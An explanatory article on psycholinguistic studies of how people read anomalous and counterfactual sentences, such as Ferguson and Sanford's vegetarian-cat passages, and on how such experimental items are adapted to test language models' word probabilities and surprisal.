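# Testing language models with psycholinguistic experiments on anomalous and counterfactual sentences

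## Human sentence experiments and language model predictions

Psycholinguistics is the experimental study of how people produce and understand language. A common method is to give people a sentence in which one word fits badly and measure their response when they reach that word. A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to words based on the surrounding text. Since the late 2010s, researchers have run language models on the same sentences to see how closely the models' probabilities correspond to the human responses. Much of this work concerns anomalies, which are words that don't fit their sentence given what the reader knows about the world or the language. Much of the rest concerns counterfactual sentences, which suppose something false and say what would follow.

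In *Anomalies in Real and Counterfactual Worlds* (2008), Ferguson and Sanford tracked the eye movements of Glasgow undergraduates as they read short passages about everyday subjects. The sentence "Families could feed their cat a bowl of carrots" is odd after a remark about hungry cats pestering their owners, but sensible after the premise "If cats were vegetarians they would be cheaper for owners to look after". Replacing *carrots* with *fish* makes the sentence odd after the vegetarian premise instead. Readers looked at *carrots* for longer in total, counting any rereading, after the remark about hungry cats than after the vegetarian premise.

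In *Counterfactual reasoning*, Li, Yu and Ettinger (2023) gave five models a version of this item, with cabbages in place of carrots. They recorded the log probabilities each model assigned to *fish* and *cabbages*, once after the false premise and once after a true one. The rest of the comparison with human results depends on how one relates these log probabilities to reading times or voltages at the scalp.

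### How a sentence experiment is built

The cat passage is one item, and an experiment has a few dozen of them. Each item exists in several versions, or conditions, which differ only in what the experimenter wants to test. The critical word is the word at which the conditions differ in fit and at which the experimenter takes the measurement. Ferguson and Sanford began with three conditions and then, in two further experiments, crossed both premises with both foods:

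| Premise | Critical word *carrots* | Critical word *fish* |
|---|---|---|
| Real world: cats are carnivores | anomalous | fits |
| Counterfactual: cats are vegetarians | fits | clashes with the premise |

The crossing matters because people may read *carrots* faster or slower than *fish* for reasons unrelated to the premise. Comparing reading times for *carrots* after each premise keeps the word the same, so any difference must come from the preceding text.

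Even so, Ferguson and Sanford matched the two sets of critical words for length and frequency, because long words and rare words take longer to read in any context. In the first experiment, *carrots*-type words averaged 5.96 characters and *fish*-type words 6.0. Their frequencies in a large corpus of British English were 81 and 63 per million words, a difference that was not statistically significant.

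A subtler control concerns word association, the tendency of related words to raise each other's probability whatever the sentence means. The word *vegetarians* might make *carrots* easier to read just by appearing nearby. Ferguson and Sanford therefore rewrote the real-world premise for their second experiment as "Evolution dictates that cats are carnivores and cows are vegetarians". Both premises now contained *vegetarians*, but only the counterfactual one applied it to cats.

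No participant read the same item twice, because someone who has just read about a cat eating carrots will hardly be surprised to read about it again. In the first experiment, 36 people read 24 items. Ferguson and Sanford divided the versions of these items over three lists, so that each person read eight items in each condition and every item appeared in all three conditions across the group. Another 82 unrelated sentences hid the pattern. Questions after half of the passages checked that people were reading for meaning, and the analysis included only participants who answered at least 90% of the questions correctly.

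A minimal pair is two sentences that differ only in the feature being tested. Linguists use minimal pairs to study grammar ("the key is on the table" against "the key are on the table"), and researchers have generated large sets of them to evaluate language models. In *BLiMP* (2019), Warstadt and colleagues used templates written by linguists to generate 67 sets of 1,000 pairs each. A model's score is the share of pairs in which it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) points out that length and word frequency need to be controlled as carefully in these pairs as in a reading experiment. Length matters because each extra word multiplies a sentence's probability by a number that is at most one. The same paper found that templates often produce implausible sentences with little variety. Implausible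 sentences are tolerable in a test of verb endings but a serious flaw in a test of anomalies, where plausibility is what is being tested.

### What experimenters measure in people

Self-paced reading is the simplest measure of reading. The participant presses a button to bring up each word or short segment, and the computer records the time between presses. Unexpected or implausible words lengthen this time. The method is inexpensive, but it splits up the text and prevents rereading.

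In eye-tracking experiments, the whole passage stays on the screen, and researchers can measure several reading times for the same region of text. Suppose a reader's eyes rest on *carrots and* for 330 milliseconds, jump back to *feed their cat* for 200, return to *carrots and* for 100, and then move on. First-pass reading time, which stops as soon as the eyes leave the region in either direction, is 330 milliseconds. Regression path time runs from the first entry into the region until the eyes leave it to the right, including any rereading of earlier text, so it is 630. Total reading time includes all the time spent on the region itself, so it is 430, plus any time from later returns. Researchers treat first-pass time as an early measure of difficulty and total time as a late one. A language model assigns a word only one probability, so anyone comparing it with human reading has to choose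 which reading time to use.

Electroencephalography (EEG) records electrical activity at the scalp while words appear one by one at a fixed pace. Averaging the recordings over many trials reveals the N400, a negative wave that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears. In *Understanding Counterfactuality*, Kulakova and Nieuwland (2016) describe its size as an index of how easily the reader retrieves the knowledge associated with a word in its context. Both a fitting context and the mere presence of a related word make the wave smaller, so a small N400 does not prove that the reader found the sentence sensible.

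Other measures use people's explicit responses. In a plausibility rating task, participants rate how plausible sentences are on a numerical scale. In a cloze task, they supply the next word of an unfinished sentence, and a word's cloze probability is the share of participants who supply it. Ettinger (2019), in *What BERT is not*, treats cloze as the best available standard for human prediction, because participants are usually under no time pressure and can use the whole context. However, cloze probabilities don't distinguish well between unlikely words. With forty participants, the smallest cloze probability above zero is one in forty, so a slightly odd word and an absurd one may both score zero.

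People's responses during reading can differ from their judgements afterwards. Ettinger describes an experiment by Federmeier and Kutas in which a man complains about the red colour that a woman's kiss has left on his face and asks her to stop wearing "that". People complete such passages with the expected word (*lipstick*) about 74% of the time and almost never with a related wrong word (*mascara*) or an unrelated one (*bracelet*). Readers' N400 responses nevertheless showed some expectation of the related wrong words. Kulakova and Nieuwland report a counterfactual example from a study by Ferguson and Cane. Participants read that David would have read a poster easily if he had been wearing his glasses, and then that he found the words *clear* or *blurry*. N400 responses did not differ between the two endings, yet people who had time to write their own continuations wrote consistent ones.

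Kulakova and Nieuwland distinguish "online" measures, which track comprehension word by word, from "offline" measures, which collect a judgement after reading. Offline answers may reflect reasoning prompted by the question itself. Whether a model behaves like people can therefore depend on which kind of human data it is compared with.

### What a language model computes

A language model's basic output is a probability for every entry in its vocabulary at a given position in a text. Models differ in which part of the text they use to compute these probabilities.

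Left-to-right models, such as OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3, compute the probability of each word from the words before it. At *carrots*, such a model has received only what a reader has read by that point. Masked models, such as Google's BERT, learn by filling in blanks using the text on both sides. A masked model that receives the full cat sentence therefore also has the information that the cat would gobble the food down happily. Ettinger dealt with this problem by choosing items in which the critical word comes last, so that all the useful context comes before it. BERT still received a full stop after the blank, which indicated that the sentence ended there.

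Raw probabilities are awkward to work with, because they are often tiny and because what matters is usually their ratio. Researchers convert them into surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability in its context:

$$S(w) = -\log_2 P(w \mid \text{context})$$

With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. A word that is certain to come has a surprisal of 0 bits, a word with probability one half has 1 bit, and each further halving adds another. With invented probabilities for the cat item after the real-world premise:

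- *fish*: P = 1/8, so surprisal = 3 bits
- *carrots*: P = 1/512, so surprisal = 9 bits

The 6-bit gap means the model gives *fish* 64 times the probability of *carrots*. If the vegetarian premise raised the probability of *carrots* to 1/32, its surprisal would fall to 5 bits, and the effect of the premise on that word would be 4 bits.

Wilcox, Gauthier and colleagues, in *Learning Syntactic Structures from String Input*, explain why such subtractions within an item are informative. Their example is "The old man the walls", in which *man* turns out to be a verb, compared with "The old manned the walls". Call the context C, the critical words w, and the property that the context must have for w to be possible X (here, that *man* or *manned* is the verb). Since w hardly ever occurs without X,

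$$P(w \mid C) \approx P(w \mid X, C)\,P(X \mid C)$$

and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$S(w \mid C) \approx \log_2 \frac{1}{P(w \mid X, C)} + \log_2 \frac{1}{P(X \mid C)}$$

The probability of *the walls* given a verb should be about the same in both sentences, so it cancels in the subtraction. The remaining difference reflects how strongly each context led the model to treat the word as a verb.

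The argument applies only partly to the cat sentences. A cat might be offered carrots in the real world, so *carrots* is possible even without the premise. More importantly, the word *vegetarians* may raise the probability of *carrots* by association alone, in which case the part that should cancel does not. A control premise that also contains *vegetarians* is therefore useful.

### Surprisal as a measure of reading effort

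The usual justification for comparing a model's surprisal with reading times is surprisal theory, the hypothesis that a word's processing difficulty is proportional to its surprisal. Hale (2001) proposed it in *A Probabilistic Earley Parser as a Psycholinguistic Model*, which won a Test of Time Award from the Association for Computational Linguistics in 2026. Hale's example was "the horse raced past the barn fell", which means that the horse that someone raced past the barn fell. Most people take *raced* as the main verb and stumble at *fell*. Hale wrote a small grammar with a probability for each rule, estimated from newspaper text, and computed at each word the total probability of all the analyses still compatible with the sentence so far. A word's surprisal is the logarithm of the factor by which it reduces that total. At *fell* the total drops by a factor of more than ten, so surprisal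 is large just where readers have trouble.

Levy (2007), in *Expectation-based syntactic comprehension*, derived the same quantity from a more general picture. Suppose a reader keeps many possible analyses of a sentence in play, each with a probability. A new word eliminates some of them. The survivors' probabilities must again add up to one, so each grows by the same factor, which is one divided by the probability of the new word. Levy measures the work of this update by relative entropy, the average logarithm of the ratio of new to old probabilities. As the ratio is the same for every survivor, the average is simply the logarithm of that factor:

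$$\text{difficulty} \propto -\log P(w_i \mid w_1 \ldots w_{i-1}, \text{CONTEXT})$$

CONTEXT stands for everything outside the current sentence, so a premise in the sentence before belongs in the calculation.

Levy calls surprisal a "causal bottleneck" because the way a system represents sentences affects predicted difficulty only through the resulting word probabilities. Two systems with completely different internal workings make identical predictions if their word probabilities agree. This makes the theory convenient for testing language models, since researchers can use a neural network's probabilities to predict reading times without assuming that the network analyses sentences as people do. It also means that good predictions are weak evidence that the network does so.

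Wilcox and colleagues cite several studies in which reading time in ordinary text rises linearly with surprisal, and one that disputes this. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, call surprisal a "linking hypothesis", an assumption that connects a model's output to a human measure. They add that larger models do not necessarily predict human reading times better, and that different models give substantially different estimates for the same words. The surprisal of a word such as *carrots* is therefore always relative to a particular model.

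### Why evaluators borrowed the materials

A high score on an ordinary benchmark may not show how a model reached its answers. In an early demonstration, *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) trained a network to predict whether the next verb in a Wikipedia sentence would be singular or plural. It was wrong in only 0.83% of cases, but a similar network that received only the common nouns of each sentence was wrong in only 4.2%, so most cases required no grasp of sentence structure. When the last noun before the verb differed in number from the subject, as in "the keys to the cabinet", the full network's error rate rose to around 6% and the nouns-only network's to 46%.

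Sentences from psycholinguistic experiments consist largely of such hard cases, because their designers had to rule out rival explanations of human behaviour. They also suit language models because, as Ettinger notes, they test the prediction of a word in context, which these models already do, so the models need no training on a new task. Tests of counterfactuals clearly needed such sentences, since earlier datasets, as Li and colleagues observe, had not systematically controlled word cues and world knowledge. When a model picks *cabbages* after *vegetarians*, it may be using the premise or only the association between the two words, and researchers cannot tell which from an uncontrolled question.

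Researchers began testing language models with psycholinguistic experiments in the second half of the 2010s. Futrell, Wilcox and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Language Models as Psycholinguistic Subjects*, credit Linzen and colleagues with introducing the approach. Futrell, Wilcox and colleagues (2018), in *RNNs as psycholinguistic subjects*, had already proposed studying networks much as one would study a human participant. They measured the networks' surprisal at *tripped* in sentences such as "The woman brought the sandwich from the kitchen tripped on the carpet". Surprisal was highest in the version that misleads people.

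These were recurrent networks, which transformers such as GPT and BERT have since replaced, and conclusions about them soon became outdated. Linzen and colleagues had judged that training on next-word prediction alone was not enough to learn verb agreement. Two years later, Futrell and colleagues could cite work by Gulordava and others in which a network trained that way reached human performance. Most of the early tests concerned grammar. Ettinger's 2019 test sets extended the method to commonsense inference, who did what to whom, and negation. Ettinger was also one of the three researchers who later tested language models on the cat sentences.

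## How people read anomalous and counterfactual sentences

Psycholinguists largely agree that readers react to some anomalies sooner than to others, and that a false premise can make an anomaly acceptable. They disagree about whether the premise acts early enough to change a reader's first response to the critical word. The answer determines what a model would have to do to match human readers.

### Impossible and unlikely events

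In 2004 Rayner, Warren and colleagues, in *The Effect of Plausibility on Eye Movements in Reading*, compared an unlikely event with one that could hardly happen at all:

- "John used a knife to chop the large carrots for dinner" (normal)
- "John used an axe to chop the large carrots for dinner" (unlikely)
- "John used a pump to inflate the large carrots for dinner" (impossible)

All three sentences make sense until *carrots*. Axes chop things and people chop carrots, so the second sentence is odd only because someone is using an axe on carrots. The third describes something impossible, since a pump can't inflate carrots. Twelve students rated 30 such items on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 meant normal. The three versions averaged 4.8, 2.9 and 1.4, and the ratings followed that order for every item.

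Another 36 students then read the sentences while an eye-tracker followed their gaze. The impossible event disrupted reading on *carrots*, while the unlikely event disrupted it only on later words. *Plausibility and perspective influence the processing of counterfactual narratives* (Ferguson and Jayes, 2018) reports that first-pass and regression path times on *carrots* were longer in the impossible version than in the normal version. In the unlikely version, only regression path time was longer, and only on the words after *carrots*.

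A later experiment by Joseph and colleagues found the same sequence in adults and children. But the effect of unlikely events is not always delayed. Ferguson and Jayes cite a 2011 study in which Matsuki and colleagues measured what people know about particular events and then built sentences from those measurements. The unlikely words in these sentences slowed readers from the first fixation, as impossible words do.

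The carrot sentences also have a weakness because the verb changes from *chop* to *inflate*. Few things can be inflated, so readers may have reacted quickly because the noun didn't fit the verb rather than because the whole event was impossible. To avoid this, Ferguson and Jayes used the same verb in all versions of an item. They also put the event into a counterfactual sentence, such as "If Emily had used a trap, she would have caught the horrible mouse", with *hook* or *balloon* replacing *trap* in the odd versions. Their 36 readers still reacted to both kinds of anomaly, in much the same pattern as before.

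The word *if* therefore does not stop people from checking whether a sentence makes sense. Supposing that Emily used a balloon gives no reason to think that balloons catch mice, whereas the premise about vegetarian cats gives a reason for the odd event that follows.

### Carrots for vegetarian cats

Ferguson and Sanford wanted to know how soon such a reason takes effect. If readers judge the passage only by the supposed world, they should have no trouble with *carrots* after the vegetarian premise. *Carrots* should cause trouble at first, whatever the premise, if readers check each word against the real world first. Each of the three experiments used a different group of 36 readers. The table gives average times in milliseconds for the critical region, which was the name of the food and the word *and*.

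| Premise and food | Exp. 1: first-pass | Exp. 1: total | Exp. 2: first-pass | Exp. 2: total | Exp. 3: first-pass | Exp. 3: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real world, *carrots* | 327 | 504 | 342 | 427 | 302 | 360 |
| Real world, *fish* | 296 | 357 | 346 | 379 | 288 | 327 |
| Vegetarian cats, *carrots* | 328 | 385 | 343 | 394 | 324 | 353 |
| Vegetarian cats, *fish* | not tested | not tested | 344 | 399 | 285 | 327 |

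In Experiment 1, readers spent about 30 milliseconds longer on *carrots* than on *fish* in their first pass, and the vegetarian premise made no difference to this. Their total reading time was 147 milliseconds longer for *carrots* than for *fish* without the premise, but only 28 milliseconds longer with it, a gap too small to distinguish from chance.

The vegetarian premise removed the extra rereading of *carrots* but not the early slowdown. Total time includes first-pass time, so it still contains those 30 milliseconds. Subtracting first-pass time from total time gives roughly the time readers spent on the region when they came back to it, which was 177 milliseconds for *carrots* in the real-world passage, 61 for *fish*, and 57 for *carrots* after the vegetarian premise. Readers who had seen the premise hesitated at *carrots* and then read on as if the word were normal. Similarly, readers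 looked back from the next few words in 32% of cases when *carrots* was anomalous, but in only 9% when the premise had made it acceptable and 12% when the food was *fish*.

Ferguson and Sanford conclude that readers check a word against their knowledge of the real world just before they fit it into the counterfactual one. They argue that this is reasonable because most of the real world's rules still apply in a counterfactual world. For example, if cats were vegetarian, they would still have owners and eat from bowls.

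Experiment 2 controlled for word association by including *vegetarians* in both premises. Ferguson and Sanford had not expected association to explain the early slowdown on *carrots*, because it should have made the word faster to read.

With this control in place, first-pass times on the critical region were practically identical in all four conditions. The early effect appeared instead in how often readers looked back from the critical region before moving on. After the real-world premise, they did so in 15% of cases for *carrots* and 8% for *fish*, compared with 10% and 8% after the vegetarian premise. Ferguson and Sanford interpret this as early difficulty with *carrots* under both premises, but they tested only the overall pattern, and most of it comes from the real-world passages. They suggest that stating outright that cats are carnivores made readers more alert, so they looked back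 immediately to check instead of pausing on the word.

Experiment 3 reused the remark about hungry cats but changed "Families could feed their cat" in the next sentence to "Families would feed their cat". *Would* suggests a habit, while *could* raises a possibility, so the researchers expected readers to rely more on what families really do. The early slowdown appeared again in first-pass times. This time it also lasted into total times, where *carrots* took 26 milliseconds longer than *fish* even though the cats were supposed to be vegetarians.

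Readers did eventually use the premise. In Experiments 2 and 3, they looked back more often from the words after the food when the food clashed with the premise, whichever food it was. After the vegetarian premise in Experiment 2, they looked back in 30% of cases for *fish* and 22% for *carrots*. This later effect took the same form each time. The evidence for an early check against reality is less consistent, because the effect appeared in first-pass times, then in looking back, then in first-pass times again. Recording several early measures gives an experimenter several chances to find an effect, so these three results support the early check less firmly than three identical ones would.

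### Was *carrots* merely less expected?

Another explanation for the early slowdown is that the premise did not lead readers to expect *carrots*. If cats were vegetarians, they would not eat fish, but their owners would not necessarily give them carrots. Nieuwland and Martin (2012), in *If the real world were irrelevant, so to speak*, point out that a premise such as "If cats enjoyed eating root vegetables" would have prepared readers much better. In plausibility ratings that Ferguson's group had collected, sentences that fitted the false premise averaged 3.6 out of 5, against 4.6 for sentences that fitted the real world. Kulakova and Nieuwland add that readers may have been expecting a different word, such as *vegetables*. People read unexpected words more slowly even in sensible sentences, so the slowdown at *carrots* may have had nothing to do with checking the sentence against reality.

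The same doubt applies to an EEG study by Ferguson, Sanford and Leuthold, in which *carrots* produced a larger N400 than *fish* after the premise that cats were not carnivores. The experimenters did not match the two words for predictability or for association with the rest of the passage.

A listening experiment by Ferguson, Scheepers and Sanford (2010) suggests that the choice of words matters. Participants heard the cat passages while looking at pictures that included a fish and some carrots. They began to look at the right food about 200 milliseconds before hearing its name, equally early for the real and the vegetarian cats. As Kulakova and Nieuwland note, the pictures showed no other food. With *vegetables* ruled out as a possible next word, participants no longer showed a bias towards the real world.

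Nieuwland and Martin tested the objection with sentences about well-known history, whose endings were equally predictable in the counterfactual and real-world versions. One of their Spanish sentences began, in translation, "If N.A.S.A. had not developed its Apollo Project", and went on to say that the first country to land on the moon would have been either Russia or America. The real-world version began with "Because" and said that NASA had developed the project. Of the four combinations, the true ones are the counterfactual premise with *Russia* and the real-world premise with *America*.

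Twenty students completed the sentences, and the intended true word had an average cloze probability of 68% in the counterfactual versions and 65% in the real-world ones. Another 24 rated the sentences from 1 (false) to 7 (true). The true versions averaged 5.6 in counterfactual sentences and 5.5 in real-world ones, and the false versions averaged 1.7 and 1.6. After these checks, 120 items remained, each with all four versions.

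If real-world knowledge interferes, *Russia* should produce the larger N400 after the false premise, since Russia did not get there first. In recordings from 27 readers, *America* instead produced the larger N400 after the false premise, and *Russia* did after the true one. The difference between false and true words was statistically the same in both cases, at a little under two microvolts. This result is more striking because *NASA*, *Apollo* and *moon* are all associated with *America*. A strong enough premise evidently overrode that association by the time the N400 appeared.

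This alternative history may have been easy to imagine, because many people know that the Soviet Union was in the race and could already have had part of the counterfactual ending in memory. *If a lion could speak* (Nieuwland, 2013) therefore used premises that break the laws of nature, such as "If dogs had gills, Dobermans would breathe under water without problems". Readers have to work out the consequence as they read, because no such animal exists. The real-world counterpart was "Because fish have gills, tuna breathe under water without problems". In the false versions, *poison* replaced *water*.

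In the first of Nieuwland's two experiments, which left out the premises, *water* in the Doberman sentence produced an N400 about 1.9 microvolts larger than *water* in the tuna sentence. The second experiment, with different readers, included the premises, and the responses to *water* in the two sentences were indistinguishable. *Poison* produced a larger N400 than *water* in both sentences, by about 3.4 microvolts on average.

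Nieuwland also checked whether word association or high predictability, rather than the premise, could explain the result. A program that measures word similarity from usage in a large body of text found *water*-type words slightly closer to the real-world sentences than to the counterfactual ones, so association should have worked against the result. To test predictability, Nieuwland split the items into a set with an average cloze probability of 83% and a set with 49%. The less predictable words produced a larger N400, but within each set the counterfactual and real-world sentences produced similar N400s.

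Neither study found a difference, but with samples of 27 and 18 readers, they cannot rule out a small one. The comparison between Nieuwland's two experiments is also less clear than the results within each, because the change in pattern was statistically reliable at electrodes towards the front of the head but only marginal across the whole scalp. Nieuwland also notes that the N400 at the critical word reflects only one moment, and that setting up the supposed world may well have taken extra effort earlier in the sentence. An equal N400 also does not mean that the brain handled the sentences in the same way throughout. Kulakova and Nieuwland report that when Nieuwland gave the moon-landing sentences to people in a brain scanner, the counterfactual ones activated areas involved in retrieving word meanings more strongly than the factual ones did.

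Predictability is the better explanation of the early slowdown on *carrots*, though one result in the cat data doesn't fit it well. In Experiment 1, the vegetarian premise surely made *carrots* somewhat more likely, but first-pass times on the word were 327 milliseconds without the premise and 328 with it. Perhaps the word went only from almost impossible to rare, and that increase was too small to affect first-pass times. Cloze probabilities can't be used to check this, because hardly anyone would write *carrots* in either case.

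According to surprisal theory, a word is harder to read the less probable it is in context. A premise therefore makes a word easier to read by making it more predictable, so predictability is part of the explanation rather than a confound to remove. The theory doesn't need a separate check against reality, provided that readers' expectations in the cat passages were as weak as the objection supposes.

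### What is supposed and what is implied

Ordinary counterfactual sentences convey something about the real world as well as the supposed one. "If Tom had studied hard, he would have passed the test" describes a supposed world in which Tom studied hard and passed, and implies that in the real world he did neither. Psychologists call this a double or dual meaning.

Two theories of reasoning differ on how people represent a counterfactual. According to mental model theory, associated with Philip Johnson-Laird and Ruth Byrne, people keep both the supposed possibility and the facts in mind. According to the suppositional theory of Jonathan Evans and David Over, people evaluate only the supposed possibility, and anything they infer about the facts comes separately, from how such sentences are used. Kulakova and Nieuwland note that neither theory specifies what should happen word by word, which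 makes both hard to test with reading data.

People can report the implied meaning when they have time. In a 1974 memory experiment by Fillenbaum, participants who read "If he had caught the plane he would have arrived on time" often believed afterwards that they had read "He didn't catch the plane". But not everyone draws the inference when asked. When Thompson and Byrne asked people what sentences about two travellers implied, about half chose the facts opposite to those in the sentence. The share rose to 67% for sentences about causes and definitions, such as one about butter that would have melted.

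Ferguson (2012), in *Eye movements reveal rapid concurrent access to factual and counterfactual interpretations*, tested whether readers access both meanings as they read. A typical passage began "If Joanne had remembered her umbrella, she would have avoided the rain". The next sentence described what actually happened: "By the time she arrived at school Joanne's hair was", followed by *wet* or *dry*. The correct word is *wet*, since the first sentence implies that Joanne forgot her umbrella. In the comparison passages, which began with "Because", she remembered it and *dry* was correct. The second of the two experiments, with 36 readers, used all four combinations of "If" or "Because" with *wet* or *dry*.

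| Premise | Critical word | First-pass time (ms) | Looked back from the word | Total time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Because she had remembered | *dry* (fits) | 246 | 19% | 322 |
| Because she had remembered | *wet* (clashes) | 289 | 19% | 443 |
| If she had remembered | *wet* (fits) | 266 | 14% | 367 |
| If she had remembered | *dry* (clashes) | 263 | 24% | 345 |

After "because", the wrong word added 121 milliseconds to total reading time. After "if", the right and wrong words did not differ reliably on either measure of time. Readers still noticed the clash, though the reading times did not show it. They looked back from *dry* much more often than from *wet*, and did so as soon as they reached the word.

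The early pattern was different in the first experiment, which had no "because" passages with a wrong ending. Readers spent longer on their first pass over *wet*, the correct word after "if", than over *dry* (277 against 242 milliseconds), though they still looked back far more often from *dry*. Ferguson attributes the difference between the experiments to the blatant clashes in the second, which may have made people read more carefully. If so, a reader's response to one sentence depends partly on the other sentences in the session.

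Ferguson concludes that readers had both meanings available at once. The supposed umbrella made *wet* harder to read than it should have been, and the implied rain made readers go back from *dry* to earlier text. Kulakova and Nieuwland suggest simpler explanations. Conditional sentences may be harder than factual ones, or readers may have trouble switching from a supposed situation back to the facts. Either could weaken readers' response to a wrong word even if they don't hold both meanings in mind at once.

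The cat and umbrella passages both begin with a false premise, but a small cue in the second sentence determines which word is correct. *Could* in "Families could feed their cat" keeps the reader in the supposed world, while Joanne's arrival at school brings the reader back to the real one. In both designs, the world that the cue ruled out still briefly affected reading, although neither set of experiments matched the competing words, such as *wet* and *dry*, for predictability.

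Other researchers have looked for the double meaning in the premise itself, before any critical word about its consequences. In a self-paced reading study by Stewart and colleagues, people read "If Darren had been athletic" faster after learning that Darren was not athletic than after learning that he was. Readers seem to expect a premise in this form to be false. In German, where the verb form alone can mark a premise as counterfactual, Kulakova and colleagues found a distinct brain response to that form within about half a second. The researchers took it as a sign of extra demand on working memory, the ability to hold information in mind briefly while using it. But the verb forms also differed between the conditions, so the response might have come from the form rather than from a second meaning.

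Kulakova and Nieuwland reviewed these studies and found no direct evidence that readers represent both meanings at the same time. They also consider the argument circular, because researchers design sentences to have two meanings, find that these take more effort, and count the effort as evidence of two meanings. Only the supposed meaning affected the N400 in the moon-landing and gill experiments, but this doesn't rule out a double representation, because each experiment used only one kind of wrong word. The first used *America*, which fits the implied facts, and the second used *poison*, which fits neither world. To measure how far the implied facts help, an experiment would need three kinds of ending after the same premise: one that fits the supposition (*Russia*), one that fits the implied facts (*America*) and one that fits neither (*Austria*). If *America* were easier to read than *Austria*,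 the implied facts would still be having some effect.

### Differences between readers

If understanding counterfactual sentences uses working memory, people with more of it should understand them better. Kulakova and Nieuwland describe an EEG study by Ferguson and Cane (2015) that tested this. In its two-sentence passages about David's glasses, both sentences were factual, both were counterfactual, or a counterfactual sentence was followed by a factual one. The last word was either consistent or inconsistent with what came before. The table shows where an inconsistent word produced a larger N400.

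| First sentence, second sentence | Lower working memory | Higher working memory |
|---|---|---|
| Factual, factual | yes | yes |
| Counterfactual, counterfactual | no | yes |
| Counterfactual, factual | no | no |

Only the group with higher working memory responded to an inconsistency inside the supposed world. Neither group responded when the text returned from the supposed world to the facts, although readers of the umbrella passages, which made the same shift, looked back from the wrong word at once. The eye-movement and N400 results therefore differ, even though the experiments tested nearly the same thing. Kulakova and Nieuwland caution that the two groups may have differed in attention or depth of processing rather than in anything specific to counterfactuals.

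Averaging over participants can hide differences between readers. If half the readers respond to an inconsistency and half do not, the average shows a modest effect that is not typical of either group. A language model's surprisal for the inconsistent word might match that average well without matching any individual reader's response.

The choice of measure and when it is taken matter just as much. To match first-pass times in the first cat experiment, a model's surprisal for *carrots* after the vegetarian premise would have to stay as high as it was without the premise. To match total times, it would have to fall most of the way towards the surprisal of *fish* in the real-world passage. To match the third experiment, the surprisal of *carrots* would have to stay above that of *fish* even after the vegetarian premise, although a few words later readers were going back more often over *fish*.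 To match the N400 results, the surprisal of an ending as predictable as *Russia* or *water* would have to be as low as that of a true word in a factual sentence.

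## Turning experimental sentences into test items

The first step in building a test is to choose an effect observed in people. Researchers have built tests from only a tiny fraction of the psycholinguistic literature, according to *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022). Some researchers collect studies of one phenomenon, such as anomalies, regardless of method, while others collect studies that share a method, such as recording the N400.

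Ettinger chose effects on which the N400 and cloze probability diverge, as they do for *lipstick* and *mascara*. They also diverge for "the restaurant owner forgot which customer the waitress had served". When *customer* and *waitress* swap places, people with time to think supply *served* less often, but the N400 to *served* stays about the same. The brain's quick response apparently makes little use of who did what to whom, and Ettinger expected models that also make little use of this information to do poorly on such items.

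Journal articles often print only an example item, so finding the rest can take some work. Ferguson and Sanford's tables show every version of the cat passage but no other item. Ettinger used 40 items from the lipstick study that the researchers had made available. For a study of sentences such as "A robin is not a bird", Ettinger rebuilt the items from the original lists of 18 subjects and 9 categories. Complete sets are sometimes online. For *Autistic Adults are Not Impaired at Maintaining or Switching*, Ferguson, Wimmer and colleagues (2021) posted all 180 of their items, which are like the one about David's glasses. Each item has six versions, two of which return from the supposed world to the facts. They recorded the N400 responses of 48 adults.

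### What counts as the expected answer

A reading experiment compares conditions and needs no right answer, but a test item usually has one. For the right answer, Ettinger used the word that people most often supplied in the cloze task. This works for the lipstick passage, where most people agree, but not for "A robin is not a", which almost any noun could complete. For that sentence, Ettinger offered two endings, *bird* and *tree*, and counted *tree* as correct because it makes the sentence true.

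The cat passage also needs a choice between two given words, since hardly anyone would write *carrots* unprompted. Li and colleagues counted an item as showing the counterfactual preference if the model gave *cabbages* a higher probability than *fish*.

That is only one of the comparisons the design allows. Liu, Oh and Demberg (2026), in *Unpredictable But Expected*, distinguish three in experiments on a different effect, in which hearing that Mary is a surprising person makes it easier to read that she dug a hole with a fork. Applied to the cats, they are:

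- facilitation: the vegetarian premise makes *carrots* more expected than it was without the premise
- inhibition: the premise makes *fish* less expected than it was
- reversal: after the premise, *carrots* is more expected than *fish*

A model can show facilitation and inhibition without reversal if *fish* starts far enough ahead of *carrots*. Li and colleagues' score counts reversals, a standard that Ferguson and Sanford's readers did not meet at the critical word. Those readers showed a preference for *carrots* only on the words that followed.

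### Placing the critical word

For a left-to-right model, the researcher can cut the text off before the critical word. A masked model may also receive the text after that word, which can reveal the answer. In one of the original items, Judith listens to her cat *meow* or *talk* and throws balls of wool for it. The wool suits an ordinary cat, so it would give a masked model that received the whole sentence an extra cue for *meow*, even after a premise about talking cats. Li and colleagues' new sentences avoid this problem because they end with the critical word.

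The model must also be able to predict the word in a single step. BERT stores common words as single vocabulary entries but splits rarer ones into several, and a blank holds only one entry. Ettinger therefore dropped every item whose expected word was split, which reduced the lipstick set from 40 items to 34 and the waitress set from 120 sentences to 88. This filtering probably removes rarer words more often than common ones, so the human averages for the full set may not describe the remaining sentences.

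### The cat sentences before and after adaptation

Li and colleagues started from 128 of Ferguson and Sanford's sentences. The models' scores on this set are all multiples of 1/32, so it apparently contains 32 items in four versions each, as the second and third experiments did. Li and colleagues then made 10,720 more items from templates, sentence frames with slots for interchangeable words. The table compares two original versions of the cat item with its template version.

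| | Ferguson and Sanford, Experiment 1 | Ferguson and Sanford, Experiment 2 | Li and colleagues, template set |
|---|---|---|---|
| False premise | If cats were vegetarians they would be cheaper for owners to look after. | as in Experiment 1 | If cats were vegetarians, people would love them. |
| Real-world premise | If cats are hungry they usually pester their owners until they get fed. | Evolution dictates that cats are carnivores and cows are vegetarians. | Because cats are carnivores, people love them. |
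| Text before the critical word | Families could feed their cat a bowl of | as in Experiment 1 | Families would feed cats with |
| Critical words | *carrots*, *fish* | *carrots*, *fish* | *cabbages*, *fish* |

Li and colleagues built the templates from pairs of causally linked events, such as liking a food and being fed it. They put each pair into a frame such as "if A liked B, C would feed A with D" and listed nouns for every slot. A had to be a meat-eater, for example, so it could be *cats*, *lions* or *tigers*. They made more sentences by swapping nouns, changing *would* to *might* and changing the tense.

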